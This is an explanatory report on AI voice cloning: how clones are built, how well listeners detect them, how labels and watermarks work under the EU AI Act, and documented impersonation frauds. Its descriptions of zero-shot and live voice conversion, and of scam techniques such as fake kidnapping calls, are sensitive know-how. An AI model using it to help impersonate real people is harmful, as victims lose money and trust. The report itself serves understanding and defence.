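# Voice cloning and the disclosure of synthetic media

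## What voice cloning is and what disclosure asks of it

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. It is used in dubbing, games, personal assistants and communication aids for people with disabilities. Criminals also use it for fraud and impersonation. Disclosure means letting people know that AI made or altered what they see or hear. One claim is that disclosure is harder for cloned voices than for images, video or text. Testing that claim requires knowing how clones are made and how they reach listeners.

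Speech synthesis is more than fifty years old. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces it from early systems that stitched together recorded fragments, through the statistical models behind the flat voices of navigation devices and call centres, to WaveNet, a neural network Google introduced in 2016 that produced far more natural sound. For much of that history, copying one person's voice meant building a new database of that person's recordings, which is no longer necessary.

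Researchers disagree about what "voice cloning" covers. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) limits the term to text-to-speech, which turns written words into speech. It excludes voice conversion, which changes one speaker's speech into another person's voice while keeping the words. The choice of software makes no difference to someone answering a phone call, so it makes more sense to define a voice clone by the result, as synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person, whichever method produced it. Synthetic speech that imitates nobody in particular, such as the stock voice of a customer-service line, is a generic synthetic voice.

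### From a short recording to a voice

Cloning by text-to-speech starts with a recording of the target, the person whose voice the user wants. A neural network called the speaker encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but ideally not the words. Developers train the encoder to detect whether two recordings come from the same person, so recordings of one speaker produce similar embeddings.

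The usual measure of similarity treats the two lists as vectors *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which runs from −1 to 1. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used this measure in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* to find similar-sounding people for a listening experiment. They described each of 220 speakers with 192 numbers and matched each one with the closest other speaker. The matches scored 0.6 on average.

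Next the user types the words. A text-analysis module works out how to pronounce them, and an acoustic model turns the result into a description of the sound, often a spectrogram, which charts the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The acoustic model also takes the embedding as an input, which engineers call conditioning. It was trained on speech from many people, each with a matching embedding, so it can produce a new sentence in whatever voice an embedding describes, including one absent from its training data. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

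The generator stays the same for every target. Older methods trained the generator further on each target's recordings, which took computing time and left the developer with a separate copy of the model for each person. Researchers call the newer approach zero-shot cloning because it needs no training on the target.

A second method uses the recording and its transcript instead of the embedding. The generator continues the recording with new text in the same voice, much as a language model continues a passage in the same style. This works because a neural codec, a learned compressor, stores speech as a sequence of codes that a model can predict one after another. Qwen (2026), the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, offers both methods in its Qwen3-TTS software. One of its codecs stores 12.5 frames a second with 16 codes in each, so three seconds of speech take about 600 codes. According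 to the team, the embedding allows cloning in real time, while the recording and transcript better preserve the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

Qwen3-TTS also needs only three seconds of reference audio, about the length of one spoken sentence. For methods that still adjust the model to the target speaker, Azzuni and El Saddik give a range of a few seconds to five minutes, reasoning that more than five minutes is hard to get in real life. More or cleaner audio still helps. Sun and colleagues report that background noise in the reference can carry over into the output, and that quality is uneven for accents that are rare in the training data.

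A clone made from three seconds of flat speech may sound flat throughout a three-minute message. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) tries to correct this by training the system to take the speaker's identity from the recording and the delivery from the text. In listening tests, the retrained system depended less on the expressiveness of the recording, so a user could still make an expressive message from a flat voicemail greeting.

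Voice cloning is also becoming an add-on to other kinds of software. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that one additional layer and a fairly short round of training let a video generator clone a voice from a short recording. The audio part of the system ran about thirty times faster without the video part. Companies that never set out to sell voices can therefore end up making cloning tools.

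### Voice conversion and live calls

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The software extracts the words and pitch from a source recording, combines them with an embedding of the target voice, and generates new audio. The source speaker supplies the timing, the hesitations and much of the emotion, all of which a text-to-speech model has to generate itself.

Both methods can produce a finished recording, and both can now run live. Live conversion works by processing speech in short chunks. *MeanVC* (2025) runs on a single core of a server processor. It collects 160 milliseconds of speech and takes about 52 more to convert it, which puts it roughly a fifth of a second behind the speaker. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of 77 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) needs about 63 milliseconds of computing for each second of speech, also without a graphics chip.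 *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) lists real-time communication as an intended use.

Text-to-speech is now fast enough for live conversation. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model produces its first sound 97 milliseconds after a request when it handles one request at a time, and after 299 milliseconds when it handles six at once. At that speed, a chatbot can write the replies and a cloned voice can speak them, with no human speaker on the line.

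For disclosure, whether cloned speech is recorded or live matters more than which software produced it. A recording exists as a file before anyone hears it. Its maker can attach information to it, a website can inspect it, and a suspicious listener can replay it. In a live call, the listener hears the speech as the software produces it, has to answer within seconds, and has nothing to examine afterward unless somebody records the call.

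### Labels and marks

Disclosure can take the form of a label or a mark. A label is something a person can see or hear without tools, such as the letters "AI" on a picture or a sentence spoken at the start of an audio clip. Marks, which only software can read, are mainly of two kinds. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin that accompanies the file, and watermarks are inaudible signals in the sound itself.

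Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code for companies under the European Union's AI Act, divide the work along the same line. Companies that build generative systems mark the output, and those who use the systems to make deep fakes label them. (A deep fake, in the Act, is AI-made image, audio or video that resembles something existing and would falsely appear authentic.)

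A label immediately informs anyone who notices it, but a mark helps only if a detector exists, someone runs it on the content, and the result reaches the person who might otherwise believe what they hear. According to the code's glossary, a detector generally works only for its own marking technique, so one company's detector normally can't detect another company's watermark.

Neither form certifies much. Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label informs people of artificial origin and is neither an endorsement nor a condemnation of the content. With a generic synthetic voice, that is nearly all a listener could want to know. With a clone, the listener may be wrong about both whether a human is speaking and whether this particular human is. Suppose a politician approves a campaign message in a clone of her own voice. The label "AI-generated" is true, and so is the listener's belief that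 the message comes from her. The same label on a forgery is also true, but the listener still has to work out that the politician had nothing to do with it.

### The path of one message

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a 40-second automated call in the voice of President Joe Biden, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues name the people and companies behind it, including Steven Kramer, a political consultant. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, received $150 for making the audio with ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning from $5 a month. Lingo Telecom transmitted the calls.

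ElevenLabs made the tool, so a single decision by the company could cover every clone. The AI Act calls such a company a provider. A provider can put a mark into all output as it leaves the system, and can offer customers a button that adds a spoken label, which Bontcheva and colleagues encourage. It generally cannot know what a customer will do with a given clip. It also has less control when it gives the software away. Qwen released its models for anyone to download, so users can alter them and run them on their own computers, where the team cannot see how they are used.

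Carpenter and Kramer were in the best position to label the call. They could have opened it by saying that the voice was synthetic, though that would have defeated its purpose. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional activity. When one person orders the audio and another makes it, it can be unclear which of them is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertisement but does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. European law did not apply to the American robocall, but the same question arises in any chain of client and contractor.

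A phone company would find it harder to disclose a cloned voice than a social media platform would. A platform holds a file and has a screen, so it can look for a mark and show a label beside the clip. A phone company passes sound along. It could block a call or interrupt it with a warning, but first it would have to know that the voice was synthetic. Barrington and colleagues point out that detection methods mostly work after the event, and that monitoring every line would raise privacy problems. The European Commission does not count businesses that only transmit other people's content as deployers, and merely encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic material.

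The voters came last and could not disclose anything, only try to find out whether the voice was cloned. Someone with the message on voicemail might have run it through a detector if they were suspicious and had some idea which one to use, but someone who answered the phone had to rely on hearing and judgment.

This path is shorter in live fraud, which involves no client, contractor or file. One person speaks into voice conversion software on a computer and calls the victim, and the call looks ordinary to the phone carrier. Only the caller could label the voice as synthetic, and the caller profits when the victim believes it is real.

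### Four premises and five questions

The case for calling cloned voices the hardest case runs as follows.

1. Listeners cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one.
2. Cloned voices do serious harm, through fraud and impersonation.
3. Marks in the audio do not survive the trip to the listener.
4. No effective legal duty to disclose applies to the call.

Therefore cloned voices are the hardest case for disclosure.

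The premise about listeners explains why disclosure is needed. Sun and colleagues observe that a synthetic voice would lose much of its power to deceive if people could reliably recognise it, and disclosure would then be only a courtesy. The premise about harm shows why disclosure matters but not whether it is difficult, since a very harmful kind of fake could be easy to label. Anyone who relies on this premise is using "hardest" partly to mean "most harmful to get wrong", which is a fair but separate meaning.

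The other two premises are about whether disclosure fails. A mark could survive transmission intact and still not inform the listener, because nobody on the receiving end runs a detector. A duty to disclose could bind every reputable company and have no effect on thieves, which is why the wording includes "effective".

The premises leave out labels, and a spoken sentence at the start of a call is much harder to lose in transmission than an inaudible signal. If labels fail for voice, it must be because nobody speaks them, or because they come too early or too late to help. The premises also leave out every other medium, so they show at most that voice is a hard case, not that it is the hardest.

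Five questions repair both gaps, because they apply equally to a voice, a photograph, a video or a page of text.

- Can people tell unaided? If they can, disclosure has less to do.
- Can a label reach them? This depends on whether the medium has room for one that people will notice before they act, and on how easily someone can cut it off.
- Does a mark survive? The test is the route the content really takes to its audience, and it includes whether anything at the end of that route can read the mark.
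- Is anyone obliged to disclose who will actually comply? A law that applies only to people intent on breaking it does little for the listener.
- How grave is the harm when disclosure fails? Money lost, votes suppressed and reputations damaged all count, and so does the speed with which a victim has to decide.

The claim would be safe if voice did worst on every question. If voice does badly on some questions and better than text or video on others, the claim depends on how much weight each question gets, and there is no neutral way to compare a lost watermark with the loss of someone's life savings.

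## Can listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one?

Someone who hears her sister's voice on the phone judges both who is speaking and whether the speaker is human, and a clone may fool her about only one of these. Tang and Groh (2026) point out in *VIPBench* that a clone listeners can't tell from a genuine recording may still not sound like its target.

Researchers test separately whether a clone sounds like the person it copies and whether it sounds human. In the first test, listeners hear two clips and say whether the same person speaks in both. In the second, they hear one clip and say whether the voice is real or AI-generated. Clones do well on both tests, but not equally well, so a single figure for how often they fool people isn't very useful.

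### Is this the same person?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of their 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, using only each person's recordings of two short prompts. They played pairs of clips, with different words in each clip, to 304 listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the speaker was the same.

Listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were of the same person. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of real recordings of one person, 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. The clones were not flawless, since 59% of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair they heard, but only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone.

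Tang and Groh ran a much larger experiment and found clones less convincing. They collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures and clones made with the commercial service Cartesia. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same person 59% of the time. They also mistook two different speakers of the same gender, age group and accent background for one person 26% of the time.

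However, these listeners often failed to match real voices too. They accepted two genuine clips of the same person 69% of the time when the clips came from different recordings, and 91% when they came from the same one. The source of the recordings probably explains much of the gap between the experiments. Barrington's speakers all answered prompts through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all change. Phone calls are more like the podcasts, since a relative may call from a street or a car, or with a cold. For such calls, it is fairer to compare clones with the 69% rate for real voices than with 100%, and listeners accepted the clones ten points less often than that.

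Listeners said "same" to 69% of genuine pairs, 59% of pairs with a clone, and 26% of pairs with a different speaker of similar background. They were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to say "same" when the voice was genuine as when it belonged to someone else, but only 1.2 times as likely as when it was a clone. Recognising a voice is decent protection against an ordinary impostor but very little protection against a clone.

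Most of these listeners did not know the voices, though. In 78% of the judgments, the listener could not pick the speaker's name from a list of four.

### Is this a human?

In older experiments, listeners detected most synthetic speech. In an online game in 2021, 472 players caught 72.9% of synthetic clips and accepted 72.7% of real ones, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In 2023, Mai and colleagues played English and Mandarin speech to a large online audience, who spotted about 73% of the fakes, as Sun and colleagues report. That result is the basis for Popular Science's *Deepfake audio already fools people nearly 25 percent of the time*.

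Those numbers are now out of date. The 2021 game used thirteen systems from a 2019 research competition, and Mai and colleagues used one speaker in each language. Neither study tested the commercial voice cloning that anyone can now buy.

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 new listeners, after giving them two examples of real voices and two of synthetic ones. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, also used ElevenLabs clones, each speaking the same words as its real counterpart. Their 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners judged 80 clips, half of them cloned, and got 59% right overall.

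In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested clones separately from generic synthetic voices. They took 40 recordings of people reading a sentence aloud and cloned each speaker's voice from about four minutes of other recordings. They also made 40 generic voices with an ElevenLabs tool that generates a voice to fit a chosen gender, age and accent. One group of 50 listeners heard the real voices mixed with the clones, and another group of 50 heard the same real voices mixed with the generic ones.

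The group that heard clones called 58% of them human, and 62% of the real voices. The group that heard generic AI voices called 41% of them human, and 81% of the real voices. Queen Mary University of London's headline, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is therefore too broad, since listeners could still hear a difference between real and generic voices.

### What a listener's verdict is worth

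Percentages alone don't separate how well listeners hear a difference from how willing they are to say "human". Trusting listeners accept most clones along with most real voices, while suspicious listeners reject many of both. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate ability from willingness.

It rests on a simple picture. Each voice gives the listener some impression of humanness, and the listener says "human" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions vary from voice to voice and are assumed to follow a bell curve. The function z turns a percentage into a distance on that curve, measured in standard deviations. If listeners call exactly half of some group of voices human, the average voice in the group sits on the threshold, and z(0.50) is 0. For the real voices in the clone experiment, z(0.62) is about 0.31, so the average real voice sat 0.31 standard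 deviations above the threshold. For the clones, z(0.58) is about 0.20. The distance between them is

d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.10.

The subtraction removes the threshold, which is the purpose of d′. A d′ of 0 means that listeners hear no difference, and 0.10 is barely above that. At 0.10, listeners would answer correctly 52% of the time if half the voices were real and half were cloned. Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and also got an average of 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

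For the generic voices, the same calculation gives z(0.81) − z(0.41), or about 1.1. The paper's average over individual listeners is 1.30. Comparing the 41% with the 62% from the clone experiment would give only 0.53, but those answers come from two groups who heard different mixtures.

Bayes' rule gives how much a listener's judgment that a voice sounds human should change her estimate that it is real. It multiplies her prior odds by the rate at which listeners call real voices human, divided by the rate at which they call clones human. For clones this ratio is 0.62/0.58, or about 1.07. If she thinks a call is equally likely to be real or cloned, and the voice sounds human to her, the probability that it is real rises from 50% to about 52%. If she starts at 90%, it rises to about 90.6%. With a generic voice the ratio is 0.81/0.41, close to 2, and the same judgment raises the probability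 from 50% to 66%.

Lavan and colleagues then played all three kinds of voice to another 50 people. The table shows those results alongside the other experiments that report both rates. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, as shown above.

| Experiment | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | d′ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | 1.07 |
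| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 81% | 41% | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all together: clones | 72% | 70% | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all together: generic voices | 72% | 39% | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 | 1.72 |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems, 2026 | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 | 2.23 |

(The Lavan paper prints a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the combined experiment, which is far too large for rates of 72% and 39%.)

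Barrington's listeners did clearly better with clones than Lavan's, although both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, and a likely reason is how the audio was treated. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and clicks from every clip, real and synthetic, and regenerated clones with audible faults. They argue that a deceiver would also throw out bad takes. But the cleaning also removed sounds from the real recordings that can help listeners recognize a human voice. Barrington's listeners were unanimously right about only six clips, all of them real, which contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um" and "ah". Lavan's d′ of 0.10 therefore applies to short, clean, read sentences, while Barrington's 0.73 is probably closer to how well listeners would do with everyday speech.

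### The cues people use

Barrington's listeners most often said they judged the voices by inflection and accent. Many also mentioned background noise, but the researchers measured the noise in the clips and found that it had no effect on accuracy. San Segundo's listeners mentioned intonation, rhythm, pauses, breathing and laughter.

Most of the cues listeners rely on are easy to copy. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four openings for scam calls, about a bank, a tax bill, a lottery and a prize, and put the same "um"s and hesitations into the scripts for human readers and for software. The 22 listeners took the hesitations as a sign of a human speaker in both the human and the synthetic clips. They heard smooth, crisp speech as artificial and emotional speech as human. Half of the clips had an urgent tone. The most common verdict was "human" for all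 four urgent synthetic clips and for two of the four calm ones.

Only 37.5% of the answers were right, but this can't be compared directly with guessing because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the voices apart, was close to zero. The synthetic voices were generic ones from a commercial service, not clones, so the gap that Lavan and colleagues found between generic and cloned voices depends on the software and on how the user writes the script. With only 22 listeners and two human readers, the experiment is better evidence about the cues than about the exact rate.

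### Doubt about real voices

Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 recordings of real voices in each experiment. Listeners judged 81% of them to be human when they heard them alongside generic voices, but only 62% when they heard them alongside clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made people doubt the real recordings.

Listeners may also be growing more suspicious of real voices outside the laboratory. Müller and Choong repeated the 2021 game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, nearly as many as before, but accepted only 64.1% of the real voices as real, down from 72.7%. The researchers conclude that people hear flaws in synthetic speech as well as ever but have become more suspicious of speech in general.

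Players became more suspicious, but they also became worse at telling real voices from synthetic ones. At the 2021 d′ of 1.21, a player who accepts 64.1% of real voices should catch about 80% of synthetic ones. Players caught only 71.2%, and d′ fell to 0.92. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the share of fakes caught changed little. Newer software probably explains the loss of ability. Players caught 76.8% of the clips from one family of research systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, almost the same as Barrington's figure for ElevenLabs clones.

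In both 2021 and 2026, players chose to take part, and the game played clips from hard-to-detect systems more often than from easy ones. Both biases push the rates away from what a random sample of people and clips would give, but they matter less when comparing the two years.

If people disbelieve a third of genuine recordings, disclosing synthetic speech solves only part of the problem. People also need a way to verify genuine recordings, which an "AI-generated" label cannot provide.

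### Language and familiarity

Knowing the language sometimes helps listeners recognise a cloned voice. In San Segundo's study, Spanish listeners recognised 71% of cloned interviews in Spanish and 49% of those in Japanese, while Japanese listeners recognised 65% of cloned audiobooks in Japanese and 37% of those in Spanish. But Spanish listeners did no better on cloned audiobooks in Spanish than on those in Japanese, and the Japanese listeners' advantage on cloned interviews was not statistically significant. Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native English speakers in 2026, although there had been one in 2021.

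Lavan's British listeners also rated British-accented voices as more real than American-accented ones, with no consistent pattern by type of voice. The familiar accent made voices more believable but did not make listeners better at judging whether they were real.

Familiarity with the speaker should matter more, because the listener can compare the clone with a voice they remember. One Spanish listener in San Segundo's experiment correctly rejected a clone of a female celebrity because its "s" sounds were too strong to be hers, which someone who had never heard her could not have noticed.

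The evidence that knowing a voice helps listeners detect a clone of it is mixed. San Segundo and colleagues review two earlier experiments. In 2015, with older software, listeners scored around 50% whether or not the voice was famous. In 2021, with a text-to-speech system, accuracy rose to about 80% for famous speakers, but a brief introduction to an unknown voice made no difference. In San Segundo's own data, knowing the celebrity's voice did not significantly help the Japanese listeners. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) is more encouraging. Its German-speaking listeners sometimes noticed that clones of a lecturer and of online creators they followed were artificial, but the experiment measured impressions of personality and was not designed to give a detection rate.

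Lavan and colleagues think a clone that deceives strangers may not deceive the speaker's partner or friends, citing research showing that they recognise the speaker from robust, detailed memories of the voice. Some of the experiments described here used the voices of celebrities and lecturers, but none tested this idea with a listener's own relatives. This is the largest gap in the evidence on listeners, since people most fear calls in a relative's voice.

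### Does training help?

Practice improves scores, but not by much. Müller and Choong's game showed players the right answer after each clip. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, with no further improvement after about twenty. Some of that gain may not be learning, because people who are good at a game tend to keep playing, and only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

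Other kinds of preparation did less. Mai and colleagues let listeners hear examples of fakes beforehand, which raised accuracy only slightly. About 41% of Bhatti's listeners had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme, and they got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training sessions improved detection.

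According to Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection*, a team led by Xiangbin Teng recorded the brain activity of thirty people as they listened to human and synthetic sentences. After brief training, their brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech, although the listeners still could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that longer training might help them do so, but that remains an open question.

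Awareness campaigns can make people more suspicious without making them better at recognizing clones. At a d′ of 0.10, a person suspicious enough to catch half of all clones would also reject 46% of genuine callers. Advice to "listen carefully for a fake" would leave her nearly as likely to hang up on a real relative as on a criminal using a cloned voice.

### From the laboratory to a phone call

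Participants in these experiments mostly knew that fakes were present, had nothing at stake, and heard clean audio through a computer or phone of their choosing. A fraud victim answers an unexpected call, is often frightened, and hears the voice over a phone line. Most of these differences should make detection harder during a real scam call.

Expectation probably matters most. In an experiment, about half of the clips are synthetic and participants are asked to find them. At home almost every call is genuine, so people reasonably need strong evidence before they doubt one. The d′ figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a listener wrongly doubts only one genuine caller in a hundred. Then z(0.99) is 2.33, and subtracting the d′ of 0.10 gives 2.23, which corresponds to accepting 98.7% of clones. She would catch about one clone in 75, or about one in 18 with Barrington's higher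 d′ of 0.73. The estimate assumes that the bell curves hold far from the middle, which the experiments did not test, but it shows how a listener can score 60% in a laboratory and, with the same hearing, almost never notice a clone on the phone.

Direct evidence on unwarned listeners is harder to find, because asking people whether a voice is fake warns them that it might be. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, came closer than most. They asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for an invented social media platform and mark any part of a clip that sounded fabricated. Half of the participants read that a hostile group was targeting the platform, and the other half read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The researchers also showed pleasant or disturbing pictures before the clips and labeled a random half of the clips "This originates from a verified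 source".

None of this had a reliable overall effect on detection. Listeners marked 8.3% of the running time of fully synthetic clips and 3.6% of the running time of real ones. The 8.3% cannot be compared with the 60% in other experiments, because the task encouraged listeners to look for short inserted passages, and a fully synthetic clip has no real speech to compare them with. When synthetic passages sat inside real recordings, listeners marked 29% of them. They also rated the fully synthetic clips as lower in quality than the real ones, so they heard something wrong but did not mark most of it. Erscoi and Kinnunen acknowledge that all the listeners knew to look for fakes, which probably weakened the effect of the warning. They conclude that laboratory tests overestimate how well people detect synthetic speech.

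Fear should also make cloned voices harder to detect, but the evidence is thin, and looking at a disturbing photograph is very different from hearing one's son say he is in jail. A frightened person has less attention to spare for inflection and can easily excuse anything odd, since people in trouble do not sound like themselves. Bhatti's listeners took emotion as proof that a voice was human, which would help a caller who feigns panic. Being unable to replay the call may matter little, since according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, neither the number of replays nor the time spent on the task made much difference to accuracy.

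Cloned voices are probably harder to detect over the phone. Traditional phone networks cut off the highest and lowest frequencies, where some traces of synthesis lie, and listeners can attribute the rest to a bad connection. Slator, a news site on the language industry, reports that Patti Adank and Han Wang compared ten human voices with their ElevenLabs clones in background noise and found the clones up to 13.4% more intelligible. The advantage held for older listeners, for Americans hearing British accents, and through a filter that imitates a cochlear implant, according to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. Listeners can understand a voice without believing it is real, and unusual clarity on a poor line could in principle give a clone away. But most people think of clarity as a good quality, so they would have to know that it can be suspicious.

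Listeners in Barrington's experiments judged longer clips more accurately, and unscripted ones too. The clips averaged about five seconds, whereas a call can last minutes. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two, although the differences were not statistically significant. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This is sensible against a recording or a text-to-speech system that handles improvised talk badly, but it should work less well against live voice conversion, in which a person supplies the hesitations and timing.

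Laboratory clones may also be better than the ones criminals use. Lavan and colleagues had four minutes of clean speech for each voice and could discard bad takes, whereas a thief may have only a voicemail greeting and can't redo a bad take in a live call. This should make criminals' clones easier to detect, but that difference is shrinking as software needs less audio, and Lavan's clones date from 2024.

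Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but they analyzed only players aged 18 to 49. Lavan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which older adults were less sensitive to synthetic speech than younger ones and found it more natural. If that still holds, the published averages, which come mostly from younger people, overstate how well the older relatives targeted in family-emergency scams can detect cloned voices.

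## Fraud and impersonation with cloned voices

Callers pretended to be grandchildren, bosses and police officers long before software could copy a voice. A sobbing impersonator can convince a frightened grandparent, so a victim who recognised the voice may have heard either a clone or an impersonator. Better evidence of cloning would be a recording of the call, a forensic test of that recording, or a confession by the person who made the clone.

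Fraudsters and impersonators mainly use cloned voices to pose as a relative in distress, an executive ordering a payment, an official making a demand, or a public figure addressing many people. The voice's role in the deception depends on how well the listener knows it. A mother can compare a relative's voice with decades of memory, while someone who gets a message from a police captain has usually never heard him speak.

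### A relative in distress

On the morning of May 14, 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number she did not know. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her statement to the US Senate's committee on aging, Del Mastro (2026) wrote that a man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then she heard a woman crying and apologising. The man came back on, claimed the daughter had witnessed a drug deal, and demanded $20,000.

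*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), published in *Fortune* that October, reports that the man kept Del Mastro following orders for five hours and told her not to speak. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places, then went to a grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter. Finding nobody there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. Martinez police are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back.

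She has no doubt about what she heard, and wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE." But the details fit a human actor as well as a clone. The woman on the line was crying, which distorts any voice, and the man had already told Del Mastro whose voice to expect. He may also have learned from his question about panic attacks how the woman should act. Tang and Groh's listeners, mostly unfamiliar with the voices, confused two similar speakers about a quarter of the time, with no fear or cover story to mislead them. A mother should do better, though perhaps not much better if she is panicking.

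News reports of the case varied in certainty. Good Morning America wrote of "suspected" AI, while WSLS (2026), a Virginia television station, stated as fact that scammers had used AI to mimic the daughter. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public list of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) calls this "a clear case" on the grounds that the scammers used AI to mimic the daughter's voice, which is the point in question. Incident counts drawn from such a list therefore partly reflect victims' impressions.

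A second case has slightly better evidence. *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call* (Patton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a resident of Boone County, Missouri, got a call that showed their daughter's name and number on the screen. A voice like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and another voice demanded money. The sheriff's office was relying on the resident's report. However, the callers must have known the daughter's number to fake it, so they had researched the family and could also have looked for a sample of her voice. The faked number also made the call more convincing, since people who see their daughter's name on the screen expect to hear her.

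### An executive ordering a payment

The best-known early case dates from 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company, who told him to pay a Hungarian supplier at once. He sent €220,000 (about $243,000). The caller rang again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused.

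The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, gave this account to *The Wall Street Journal*. Security companies still cite the case, as 63SATS's *Mission Possible* does in a post about a later fraud. The evidence for a clone was that the executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, but a good impressionist can copy both. Cloning was also much harder in 2019 than it is now. The case may well have involved a clone, but it is weak evidence that criminals were already using them.

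Recent losses are far larger. In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, Cole (2026) writes that scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February 2026 and that a private bank transferred $108 million. She mentions the case only in passing and doesn't give the evidence that the voice was cloned.

Lists of voice-cloning frauds often include the loss at Arup, a British engineering firm, although it involved video too. In January 2024, a finance worker in its Hong Kong office joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the worker made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million, according to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet. Arshad adds that the worker had suspected phishing until he saw and heard people he recognised. The faces and the presence of several colleagues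 helped convince him, so it is hard to say how much a cloned voice alone would have achieved.

### An official making a demand

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in what sounded like the voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office. The scammers, who also used his picture, wanted money over a fake arrest warrant. Cole reports no payment. Sheriff Chris Blackmon told the television station News 6 that they had cloned Moser's voice. The Florida Sheriffs Association's *Sheriff Chris Blackmon* confirms that Blackmon is the sheriff, although Cole's article gives Moser that title. News 6 describes the cloned voice as a captain's, and *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) calls it the voice of a real deputy.

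The evidence in this case is stronger than for the kidnapping calls because a voicemail is a recording. Moser can say whether he left it, and colleagues can compare it with how he speaks. These checks rule out Moser as the speaker but not a human mimic, and Cole mentions no forensic test.

It is also unclear what the clone added. In July, a Florida woman lost $34,000 in a phone scam (Herbet, 2026, *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say*). Earlier in October, police arrested a woman in a $15,000 scheme linked to prison inmates in Georgia (Lindsay, 2026, *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam*). Callers posed as officers in both cases, and neither report mentions a cloned voice. Most residents have never heard Moser speak, so they could hardly recognize a clone of his voice. The clone might help convince someone who checks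 by looking up a video of him, but the name, the picture and the threat of arrest probably account for most of the scam's effect.

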